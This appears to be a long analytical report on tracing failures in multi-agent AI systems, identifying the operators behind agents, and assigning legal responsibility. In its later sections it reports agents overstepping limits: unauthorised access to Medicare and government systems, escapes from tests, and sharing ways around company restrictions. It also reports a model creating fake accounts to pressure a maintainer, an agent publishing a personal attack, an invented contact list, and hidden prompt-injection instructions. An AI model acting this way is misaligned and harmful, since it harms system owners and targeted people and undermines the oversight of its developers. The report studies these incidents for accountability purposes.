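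4. The payment agent pays $40.

The money left at step 4, but the payment agent acted correctly on what it received. If the photo agent had got step 2 right, the retailer would have kept its $40. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call such a mistake a decisive error. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake at step t is decisive if:

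Z(the run as it happened) = 1 and Z(the run with step t corrected) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest counts as the cause. A judge, usually a language model, reads the transcript and names an agent and a step. Agent-level accuracy is the share of failures in which the judge names the right agent, and step-level accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step. A judge that answered "photo agent, step 1" would be right about the agent and wrong about the step.

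Now suppose a customer's claim is refused even though the kettle really is broken and arrived nine days ago. The photo agent missed the damage, and the policy agent misread the date and counted 90 days. Either error was enough for a refusal, so correcting only one doesn't change Z. The run therefore has no decisive error, although it contains two serious mistakes.

The same two agents can produce the opposite problem. A customer files a claim for an undamaged kettle that arrived 90 days ago. The photo agent wrongly detects a crack, and the policy agent counts nine days since delivery instead of 90. Correcting either error would have stopped the payment, so both are decisive, and the photo agent gets the blame only because it acted first.

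In the wrongful refusal, which error counts as decisive also depends on how the definition is worded. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agents act correctly after the corrected step. Read strictly, this means that if the photo report were corrected, the policy agent would also read the date correctly, so the photo agent's error is decisive after all. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead let the rest of the run unfold after the correction, so the policy agent may misread the date again.

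### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems and called the collection Who&When. The agents were answering questions that required searching the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. In 126 of the runs, a program had assembled a team of agents for the question, and these transcripts have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and some run to 130 steps.

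Three experts divided up the transcripts, named the agent and the step they held responsible for each failure, and marked the answers they were unsure of. They discussed the unsure ones until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. This took 84 hours in all. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers, so some of the labels treated as correct were settled by discussion.

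The researchers then tried three ways of using a language model, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o, as the judge. The model either read the whole transcript at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the transcript contained the error. Reading everything at once was best for naming the agent, with 53.5% correct, well above the roughly 21% expected from random guessing. Reading step by step was best for finding the decisive step, but its 14.2% was barely above the roughly 12% expected from guessing. On the longest transcripts, of 93 steps or more, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

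The judge was more useful across many failures. All three methods correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents made decisive errors most often. A retailer could therefore use such a judge to decide which agent to repair first, even if it were unreliable on any one refund.

### Better methods and newer models

Liao and colleagues improved on these results without a newer model. Their method starts from the wrong final answer and works back through the information that went into it. It then follows the errors forward to find which spread and which another agent corrected, and separately looks for loops in which agents keep repeating something that fails. This leaves at most four candidates, and GPT-4o judges which correction would have made the run succeed.

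Newer models do about as well with a plain prompt. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several on part of Who&When in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Their percentages correspond to 63 short transcripts and 28 long ones. The table gives the best score in each column, so the two scores for short transcripts, or for long ones, sometimes come from different methods or models.

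| Judge | Short: agent | Short: step | Long: agent | Long: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o without the correct answer | 51.1% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o without the correct answer | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic | 66.7% | 52.4% | 82.1% | 39.3% |

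Step-level accuracy has roughly tripled on short transcripts and about quadrupled on long ones. There are only 28 long transcripts, so the newer models' lead over Liao and colleagues' method amounts to one or two cases. Length is also less of an obstacle than it was. Liao and colleagues report that their method's step-level accuracy held up fairly well as transcripts grew, though the method identified the wrong agent more often on some of the longer ones.

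People find long transcripts harder too. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes 486 failures that people labelled. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the labellers' agreement on which step was decisive was 0.91 for customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for programming runs, which averaged 120. The tasks also differ, so length may explain only part of the gap.

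Zheng and colleagues also asked whether weak judges lack the ability to find the faulty step or just fail to report it. They worked with small open models, whose internal activity they could inspect. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's activity as it read a transcript, and used it to score how likely each step was to be the faulty one. With a seven-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, the probe found 48% of the faulty steps in short transcripts, while the model itself found 14% with the best prompt. They then located the parts of the network that attended most to the faulty step and strengthened their influence on the answer, which raised the model's own score to 30%.

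They conclude that the models hold information about the failure that their answers don't use. The improvement from 14% to 30% supports this. The probe's score is weaker evidence, because the probe was trained on labelled failures and the prompted model was not. Some of its advantage may come from learning where in a transcript the labels usually fall. The technique also requires access to a model's internals, which a retailer that rents a model from an AI company does not have.

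### Fuller records of the run

Who&When's transcripts contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read. If the policy agent counts 90 days, such a transcript may not show whether it misread the order or the database gave it the wrong date. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When cannot be attributed reliably for this reason.

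They collected 220 new failures from three systems, including one in which a single agent does the work through separate planning and tool-using parts. They recorded each part's instructions, the messages and context it received, its output and its exchanges with tools. They then gave the same judge more or less of this record, along with the correct answer to the task:

| What the judge had | Right agent | Right step |
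|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| The full record | 66% | 30% |
| The full record and a way to rerun parts of the run | 67% | 33% |

This is the best evidence that logs matter, since the judge and the failures stayed the same and only the record changed. Logs also seem to have limits, since the judge still missed about 70% of the decisive steps with everything on record. Early errors were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One's runs, the judge found 52% of the decisive steps that fell in the last third of the run but only 8% of those in the first third, perhaps because a bad plan can look reasonable until an agent acts on it much later.

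### How reliable are the answers that judges are scored against?

A high score can also come from a pattern in the labels. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied single agents serving simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Most of the failed agents gave up and handed the customer to a person when they could still have finished the task. Replaying the runs confirmed a step that made success impossible in only 66 of 596 failures. In the rest, the label goes by convention to the step where the agent gave up, usually at or near the end. Always guessing the last step was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time in the paper's tests, but little better than chance on failures where replay had confirmed the step. Several published methods still beat such guesses on other data, so the progress since 2025 is not only due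 to where the labels fall.

When researchers plant the errors, experts don't have to guess at causes. *ReCast* (2026) describes the benchmark Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 failures made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the runs that then failed. But planted errors can leave traces that give away their location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one of the agent systems, no reasoning followed the planted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning found it 99.7% of the time. Planting one error per run also builds in the assumption that each failure has one cause, but according to *DeFA* (2026), some of these runs still have several acceptable answers.

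In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 of the Who&When failures and considered the label uncertain in 14. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. In nine of the uncertain runs, the agents had tried several strategies in turn, each of which could go wrong at its own point. In one run, the coordinating agent told a web-browsing agent to click a button that did not exist. The browsing agent could have reported this, but clicked something unrelated instead. Ma and colleagues think it would be wrong to blame either agent alone.

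Experts who work separately disagree even more. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts each marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and just one expert marked 56.1%. The paper argues that models look worse at attribution than they are because most benchmarks accept only one answer. It therefore scored models on how closely their ranking of suspect steps matched the experts' ranking, with 1 as a perfect match. On the longer runs, the best model scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random rankings.

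That is well above chance but still far from the experts' ranking. Some of the disagreement is also about how the agents should have worked rather than what caused the failure. One expert may expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts them writing code. In and colleagues deliberately left such choices to the experts.

### More than one cause

Suppose the retailer adds a checking agent whose only job is to compare each photo report with the photo, and this agent lets the false report of a crack through. By Zhang and colleagues' rule, the photo agent caused the wrongful payment because it made the earliest decisive error. Chen and colleagues instead define the decisive step as the one where failure becomes inevitable. The run was recoverable until the checking agent missed the error, so they would blame the checking agent. Both verdicts fit the same log. They differ on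 how much an agent may rely on the next one to catch its mistakes, which more logging cannot settle.

Some researchers have stopped looking for one culprit. *ASCon* (2026) treats the right answer as a set of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps. *POIROT* (2026) tests faults in a simulated rehabilitation clinic where the answer can be any combination of seven components, including hardware and a person. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, go further and grade each contribution, using a measure from the philosophy of causation:

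responsibility = 1 / (errors that must be corrected together + other events that must be held fixed)

In the wrongful refusal, the retailer would have had to correct both errors to change the outcome, so each agent's responsibility is 1/2. In the wrongful payment for the old, undamaged kettle, correcting either error would have been enough, so each agent's responsibility is 1. These grades are not shares of blame, so they need not add up to 1. Du and Chen also distinguish causing harm from breaking a rule. The payment agent helped cause the wrongful payment but broke no rule.

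Du and Chen tested this on teams of agents solving school mathematics problems, in which three solvers sent answers to an aggregator that had to combine them correctly. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible. The share was this high partly because the researchers planted many of the faults and gave the aggregator a duty that would have prevented most of them. When they kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of who was at fault changed in 69.8% of cases.

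A language-model judge asked to find the culprit may also blame somebody when nobody is at fault. Du and Chen simulated 300 such incidents, and the judges named somebody every time, although the prompt let them answer "none". Du and Chen's own method blamed nobody, but they built the incidents around the same theory of responsibility that the method uses, so its perfect score shows mainly that the calculation works as designed. The judges' failure is the more useful result, though it comes from older open models, and stronger ones may be more likely to answer "none".

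Accident investigators have long dealt with accidents that have several causes. Du and Chen modelled their test incidents on 42 public records of accidents involving robots. In the most common fatal pattern, a machine starts up and strikes a worker during maintenance because nobody ordered it to stop first. Since the fault is a missing command, every command in the log may be correct, and a judge looking for the first wrong step would then find none.

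Knight Capital's trading loss also had several causes, from the disused program still on one server to the warning emails that staff did not read. If Knight had fixed almost any one of them, it would probably have lost much less. Looking for the earliest error would lead to whoever left the old program in place years before, which would not help much in preventing the next failure. The SEC did not have to choose among the causes because its case was against the firm, which was responsible for all of them.

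### What better records can settle

Reid and colleagues give three reasons why people may not find the cause of a failure. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to pick out of a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. They think better record-keeping can address the first two.

Chen and colleagues' results support this for incomplete records, but only partly for the difficulty of identifying the decisive step. Even with the full record and the correct answer, their judge missed most of the decisive steps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that investigators can draw the wrong explanation from a complete record, for example by blaming the step at which the error came to light.

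Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from different companies share computers and a group chat. While the agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them that there was no list. A note of who had created the file, and from what source, would have exposed the mistake early. But it would not have traced the failure to one agent, because o3 invented the list, Sonnet made it look real, and the other agents ignored the people who corrected them.

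Investigators can test what a software agent would have done with a different instruction, which they can't do with a human worker. An engineer can restore the agent's saved state, change one message and run it again. Ma and colleagues did this with failed runs of Magentic-One. Their changes made 18% to 28% of the runs succeed, depending on the set of tasks, and confirmed or ruled out 30% to 60% of the suspected causes. An exact replay requires control over the model version and settings. With a model that another company hosts, the same input may give different outputs, so the engineer has to run it many times and can only estimate how likely the change was to help.

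People also need to trust the log if they are going to argue over it. In Du and Chen's design, each agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it acted on, and the system seals the record so that later changes or deletions can be detected. This list is only the agent's own account, and it has the same weakness as the "confession" of the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, so Du and Chen also check causes by replay. The design can't detect anything that influences an agent outside the recorded messages.

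How accurate attribution has to be depends on its purpose. At the accuracy Chen and colleagues measured with full records, a judge that examined 100 of the retailer's failures would name the wrong agent in about 34. This may be good enough for deciding which agent to test first, because a second look takes little effort and the errors partly average out, but it is not good enough for making a supplier pay for a particular loss. For that, a person would have to check the verdict, and the experts' disagreements suggest that even careful people will not always agree.

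For a company that runs all of its own agents, tracing a failure is an existing problem made harder. The old remedies of keeping full records, giving each worker a defined duty and accepting that a failure can have several causes still help, though they take more work. Reid and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which people answer for which parts of the system, so that someone can take responsibility without first finding a single agent that caused the failure. The retailer can refund a wronged customer and fix both the photo agent and the policy agent without deciding which contributed more to the failure.

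Better logs help less when no agent made a mistake, because there is no faulty step to find. They also help less when the chain of agents extends outside the company. If a customer's own agent sent the picture of the kettle, the retailer has only its own record of the exchange and may not know whose agent it was dealing with.

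## Can an agent be traced to the person or organisation behind it?

Suppose a customer's own agent files a refund claim for an undamaged kettle, and the retailer pays $40. To get the money back, the retailer has to work along a chain:

act → agent instance → deployer → principal

Suppose an AI assistant files a claim with a retailer on a customer's behalf. Tracing the claim means connecting the act (the claim) to the instance (the single run of the software that filed it), the deployer (the company that offers the assistant) and the principal (the customer). A popular assistant may have thousands of instances running at once, and usually nobody can see the whole chain. The retailer's log connects the claim to an internet address or a login. Only the assistant company's records connect the instance to a user account, and only payment details or an identity check connect the account to a person.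 If the company has deleted its records, the retailer may know which assistant filed the claim but not for whom.

### Where the chain breaks

When agents and people share credentials, tracing fails at the first step. If the retailer's three agents and two clerks all log in to the payment system as "refunds", nobody can tell from the log which of them made a payment. The token that the PocketOS agent found had the same weakness. It identified only the company's account, so Railway couldn't have used it to tell the agent from an engineer.

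Some credentials reveal even less about who is using them. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes OpenAI's account of how its agents used four Australian government websites in ways OpenAI had not intended. The New South Wales statistics bureau's crime-mapping tool supplies credentials to visitors' browsers, so having them doesn't identify the visitor. At the Victorian health department, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. A record of that key would lead to its owner rather than to OpenAI.

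The agents also collected statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare through other companies' browsing and download services. The institute's logs would probably show those services' addresses. Similarly, when one agent hands part of its task to another company's agent, the website receives requests only from the last agent in the chain.

Short-lived copies of an agent are hard to trace to the user they served. A cloud service can start a copy, run it for forty seconds, erase its memory and give its internet address to someone else. After that, the copy can be traced to its user only if the deployer recorded who that was.

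There may also be no company to ask, because anyone with a suitable computer can run an agent on a model with downloadable weights. The deployer and the principal are then the same unknown person.

Even a complete chain may lead to someone who did not ask for the act. In *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, Tang and Saadé (2026) point out that a principal's instructions to an agent may be indirect, out of date or only partly specified. They want records of what the agent did, what authority it had and how that authority passed between agents. Microsoft funded their paper and Saadé manages an AI security product at Cisco, so companies that sell such tools have an interest in the recommendation. It is still sound, because a customer who asked for "any refunds I'm owed" is in a different position from one who asked for a false claim.

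### What deployed agents disclose

The best evidence on how agents identify themselves is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, including chat assistants, browser agents and platforms on which businesses build their own. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. Business platforms generally leave that duty to the customer, so a retailer that builds its refund agent on one has to tell shoppers itself.

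Websites can sometimes recognise an agent from the requests it sends. Every browser sends a user-agent string, which names the software making the request. Anyone can copy this string, so a website also needs a list of the internet addresses the agent uses. The developers of seven of the 30 agents publish both. Six other agents send a string like Chrome's from a home or local address, which makes them look like ordinary visitors. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

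An agent that runs inside the customer's own browser uses the customer's internet connection, so it can show a home IP address without anyone trying to disguise it. The retailer then can't tell that an agent filed the claim, but the address may lead to the right household more directly than a data centre's would.

Staufer and colleagues recorded what developers say publicly and did not test the agents, so some agents may identify themselves even though nobody has documented it. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The figures also predate most of 2026, so they are a baseline rather than a current count.

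Some developers defend the lack of identification. Perplexity, whose Comet browser carries out tasks on websites, argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for someone works just like a human assistant. It uses this argument to justify ignoring robots.txt, a file in which a website asks automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. Amazon has threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity's comparison has some force, since shops don't usually ask who sent a customer. But a suspicious shop can ask a human assistant who sent them, and it can notice if the same person keeps coming back.

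Agents' share of web traffic is hard to measure for the same reason. The security company Imperva estimated in its *2025 Bad Bot Report* that automated programs generated 51% of web traffic in 2024. Imperva sells software that blocks bots, so it benefits from a high figure. Its estimate also includes search engine crawlers and simple scripts, and it would leave out agents that pass for people.

### An agent without a named owner

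In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers. The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh's motives and character, as Shambaugh described in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

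Shambaugh knew from the start that this was an agent, because he read on its website that it ran on OpenClaw. But he could not tell from its name or website who had set it up. The operator later came forward, still anonymously, and called the agent a social experiment. The agent had therefore disclosed that it was an AI, which most agents in the index do not promise to do, without making its operator identifiable. GitHub, where the agent had its account, might have held an email or internet address that could have helped trace the operator, but a volunteer has no power to demand it.

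### An owner that did not know

The Australian Medicare case went differently, because the agent belonged to a large company with detailed records. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent had difficulty finding the figures and gained access to non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service run by Services Australia, a federal agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of messages that the government tabled in parliament:

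| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the service | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness in the service | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity bodies have been told | 92 |

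For up to 54 days, apparently nobody knew whose agent had been in the system, not even OpenAI, which owned it. OpenAI found out only because a more serious incident, the break-in at Hugging Face, led it to search what Information Age describes as billions of evaluation and training runs. The Australian government remained unaware for roughly another month. A reporting deadline could shorten the delay between OpenAI finding out and the government being told, but not the time OpenAI took to find out. OpenAI then wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours.

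Services Australia also depended on OpenAI to learn what had happened. The email of 10 September said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the later statement that Gibson quotes lists credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Both accounts say OpenAI found no access to individual patients' records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response.

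Researchers have questioned whether the agent needed to hack anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that archived code from the website directed visitors to an address that required no login, and that by 25 September neither side had released the agent's activity logs. Three days later, OpenAI said that the model had run commands and written files, which goes beyond opening a page the site pointed to. The dispute makes little difference to tracing the agent, because on either account it needed no login of its own, so the service had no account name to record.

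The Medicare case was one of many. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents and was analysing about 50 petabytes of data to find the rest, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). A developer that has to search that much data to learn what its agents did cannot quickly tell an outsider whether a particular agent was one of its own.

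Outsiders can sometimes trace an agent to its owner without the owner's help. In late August, two researchers searching the open web for signs of unauthorised agent activity found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German site for programmers. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) describes how the edits led them to OpenAI's agents, which had been using the site to share ways around the company's restrictions. OpenAI had learned of the May incident weeks earlier but had not made it public. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged the agents were its own. The researchers could trace the agents because the messages were on a public site, whereas no outsider could have searched Services Australia's internal logs in the same way.

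### Agents that escaped from tests

Other developers' models also entered real systems during tests in 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). In all of these cases, the developer could confirm whose model it was because it ran the model or could check its records.

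Knowing which model an agent uses is not enough to identify who is running it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, described an example in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), published in October. During one of the institute's tests in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The fake accounts made one agent look like several people. Even if the maintainer had recognised Claude's writing style, that would have pointed to Anthropic, which built the model, rather than the institute that was running it.

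### How identifiers and signatures would work

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed agent identifiers as one of three ways to make agents easier to oversee, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea, proposing an identifier for each instance of an AI system rather than only for each product, so that people who deal with an instance can look up information about it.

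For the kettle claim, it could work like this:

1. The customer starts a task, and the assistant company creates an identifier, such as A7319, for that instance. It records which account the instance is serving.
2. The agent attaches A7319 to the claim.
3. The retailer looks up A7319 and learns which company deploys the agent and where to send complaints. It does not learn the customer's name.
4. If the claim proves false, the retailer reports A7319. The company can stop the instance, check the account and, if the law requires it, reveal who the customer is.

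A car's number plate works in much the same way. Other drivers can write it down, but only the registry can connect it to an owner.

A dishonest agent could simply copy another agent's identifier, so the retailer needs proof that the assistant company really issued it. Digital signatures provide this. The company has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes. Software combines the private key with the request to produce a signature, and the retailer uses the public key to check it:

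signature = Sign(private key, request)

Verify(public key, request, signature) = true or false

If someone changes $40 to $400 in a signed part of a request, the signature check fails, because nobody can produce a valid signature for the new text without the private key. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests using a published internet standard. The signature proves that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but doesn't show which user asked for it.

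### How a principal would delegate authority

A delegated credential also identifies the person or organisation the agent acts for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building it on the systems that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. For example, a customer who wants an agent to claim a refund first logs in with a service that can vouch for them. This produces a credential for the customer, and the agent has a separate one that describes the agent. A third, signed credential links the two and states what the customer has allowed, such as "may file refund claims with this retailer, up to $50, until Friday". The agent presents this third credential with the claim, and the retailer checks the signature, the limit and the date.

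A similar method can cover sub-agents. When the agent passes work on, it issues a further credential that refers to its own and grants no more than it has:

sub-agent's authority ⊆ agent's authority ⊆ customer's authority

The retailer can then follow the references back to the customer, even if the agent that filed the claim existed for only a few seconds. It can also refuse a claim for $60 without investigating anything. These methods answer different parts of the question:

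| Method | What the retailer can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Published name and addresses | Which company's computers sent the claim | Which instance and which customer |
| Signed request | That the holder of the company's key sent exactly this claim | Which customer, unless the request includes more |
| Agent identifier | Which instance sent it, and whom to ask about it | The customer's name, unless the deployer reveals it |
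| Delegated credential | That someone granted the agent this authority | Whether that person wanted this particular claim |

### What identification can't do

All of these methods depend on the operator's cooperation. The person behind MJ Rathbun could have left out any identifier, and so could a fraudster running a model on a rented computer. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers, but they would first have to tell those agents from people. If they can't, the only consistent rule is to ask every visitor for proof of identity, including people who have never used an agent. Visitors would lose a lot of privacy so that websites could stop false refund claims, and the loss would be much more serious on a website about an illness or a political cause.

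Identifiers also create a privacy problem for the people who use them. If an assistant shows the same identifier everywhere, websites can combine their records and track its owner, as advertisers do with cookies. Using a different identifier for each website prevents this, but the deployer can still link them all, which gives it a record of everything its customers' agents have done. That record would be valuable to thieves and governments. Chan, Ezell and colleagues recognised that their measures could harm privacy and concentrate power in a few companies.

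Anyone who steals an ordinary access token can act as its owner, so the thief's actions are traced to the wrong person. Developers can limit the damage by making tokens expire within minutes. They can also tie each token to a private key so that a copied token is useless without the key, although a thief who takes over the whole computer gets both the token and the key.

Hidden instructions are harder to deal with because the attacker doesn't have to steal anything. Suppose a hidden instruction on a web page causes the customer's agent to file a false claim. Every signature is valid, the claim is below $50, and the chain leads correctly to a customer who did nothing wrong. Finding the person who wrote the instruction requires a separate investigation, starting with what the agent read.

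Adoption is at an early stage. In the only systematic count, one agent out of 30 used signing, and there is no comparable count for delegated credentials. Payment companies have a strong reason to adopt delegated credentials because they need evidence when a customer disputes a purchase. In September 2025, Google announced a payment protocol in which customers sign "mandates" that state what an agent may buy, but the announcement doesn't show how many purchases use it. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure that other controls depend on.

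### Botnets and other anonymous visitors

Websites have always dealt with visitors they can't identify. When police investigate an anonymous threat, they take the internet address and the time from the website's log and ask the internet provider which subscriber was using that address. They then have to establish who in the household was at the computer. This process can fail because some providers share one address among many customers, and the provider may have deleted the record.

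Botnets, networks of hijacked devices, are an even closer comparison. In 2016, the Mirai botnet took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices and used them to overwhelm websites with traffic. The addresses in the victims' logs belonged to people who did not know their devices were taking part. American investigators found Mirai's three creators, who pleaded guilty in December 2017, more than a year after the first large attacks. By then the creators had published the code, and other people were running their own botnets.

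Tracing an agent's anonymous operator is much like tracing anyone who acts anonymously online. Investigators can still follow payments, account registrations and rented computers, and they will often fail, as they do now. But agents also make such acts take less time and effort. Writing a personal attack on a stranger used to take an afternoon, and a person willing to spend that long usually had a motive that could help investigators identify them. An operator who gives an agent only loose instructions may have no connection with the victim, which leaves investigators without that clue.

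The Medicare case departs further from the older pattern. Mirai's creators knew what they had done, so investigators were looking for people who were hiding. In June and July, OpenAI did not yet know about its agent's access, so it was not hiding the agent's identity. Questioning suspects or staff does not help when nobody at the source knows of the act. Logs are the substitute, and they worked in this case, though slowly. By the test of old remedies, the problem is therefore intensified for developers that keep full records and search them. It is closer to a new problem where nobody keeps records, because the older methods depend on at least the culprit knowing of the act.

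Security teams have also learned to protect websites without finding out who is attacking them. They filter traffic, block addresses that send too many requests, and shut down the servers that control a botnet. The retailer can similarly pay refunds only to the card that bought the kettle, hold the money until the kettle comes back, or require a deposit from agents it doesn't recognise. None of these measures requires knowing who owns the agent, and they work equally well against a dishonest person.

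They do not help Shambaugh, who had no payment to withhold. A maintainer can block an agent from the project, but must know whom to ask before they can make someone take down a post or pay for the harm.

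## Who answers in law for what an agent does?

Even if Shambaugh had learned who set up the agent that attacked him, he would still need a legal reason why that person should take the post down or pay for the harm. The operator and the company that built the model could both make excuses of a kind that people made long before AI agents existed. The operator could say that nobody told the agent to write about him, and the company could say that it knew nothing about matplotlib.

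### Older ideas about blame

The political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in 1980, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say, even in principle, which of them is morally responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) extends it to AI agents, because one company may design the model, another adapt it and a third use it, and each may contribute to a harm.

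In 2004 another philosopher, Andreas Matthias, described a "responsibility gap". People usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because that person could have predicted and controlled it. Matthias argued that this reasoning fails for machines that learn, because their makers and operators cannot predict the machines' later behaviour. Nobody then seems to deserve the blame, unlike in Thompson's example, where every official is partly to blame.

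But Matthias was writing about moral blame, and the law often makes people pay even when they are not to blame. An employer pays for a delivery driver's careless crash even if the employer chose and trained the driver well. Victims can therefore be compensated despite the responsibility gap, which matters most where they have to prove that someone was careless.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who wrongly takes the blame, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. For example, many accounts of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant blamed the operators, although a misleading indicator light had helped to hide an open valve from them. A clerk who reviews hundreds of an agent's decisions a day is in a similar position, because even people whose only task is to review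 requests approve many bad ones.

### What the law of agency explains

Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, starts from two older fields that study people who act for others. The common law of agency sets out the duties that such a person, the agent, owes to the principal, the person they act for. Principal-agent theory, from economics, studies the problems with delegation when the agent knows more than the principal or wants something different.

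The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, though it adds the words "at present". Scholars disagree about whether that should change. Kolt uses the law of agency to identify what can go wrong with AI agents, without claiming that they are agents in the legal sense. In one example, a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website.

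That instruction doesn't name the website, the goods or the acceptable ways of selling them. Agency law has long required human agents with vague instructions to infer reasonably what the principal wants and, in some circumstances, to ask. They must also tell the principal important facts. This duty to disclose is harder to apply to software, because researchers can't yet reliably establish what a model "knows" or whether it reports this accurately.

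A human agent also owes the principal loyalty, and so may not secretly profit from a deal or help the other side. An AI agent may have no interests of its own, but the company that supplies it does. Meta plans to charge shops a fee on sales that Muse helps to complete, so it could earn more when Muse's users buy more. Agency law would require a human shopping assistant to disclose such an arrangement. The law also generally allows an agent to appoint a subagent only if the agent reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when the agent can't reach the principal.

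### Why rewards, monitoring and punishment may fail

Principals usually control human agents by rewarding good work, monitoring them and punishing misconduct. Kolt argues that each method may fail with AI agents.

A sales commission works because the salesperson wants money, but an AI agent has no use for a commission. A developer could perhaps train an agent to care about its own funds, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Kolt adds that rewards often address the wrong problem, because AI agents tend to fail from incompetence rather than lack of motivation. The events of 2026 weaken this point, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were highly competent and the problem was how they used their skill.

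Monitoring people is already imperfect, since clients often hire experts for knowledge the clients themselves lack. AI agents act faster and in greater volume, and they sometimes do things nobody thought to watch for. Other AI agents could monitor them but may share the same faults. Kolt accepts, though, that software is easier to record and experiment on than an employee.

Punishment has the least effect on AI agents. The prospect of being dismissed, sued or publicly discredited by the principal deters human agents from misconduct, but an AI agent has no savings or career to lose. The principal can still switch it off, though that may be expensive if a business depends on it.

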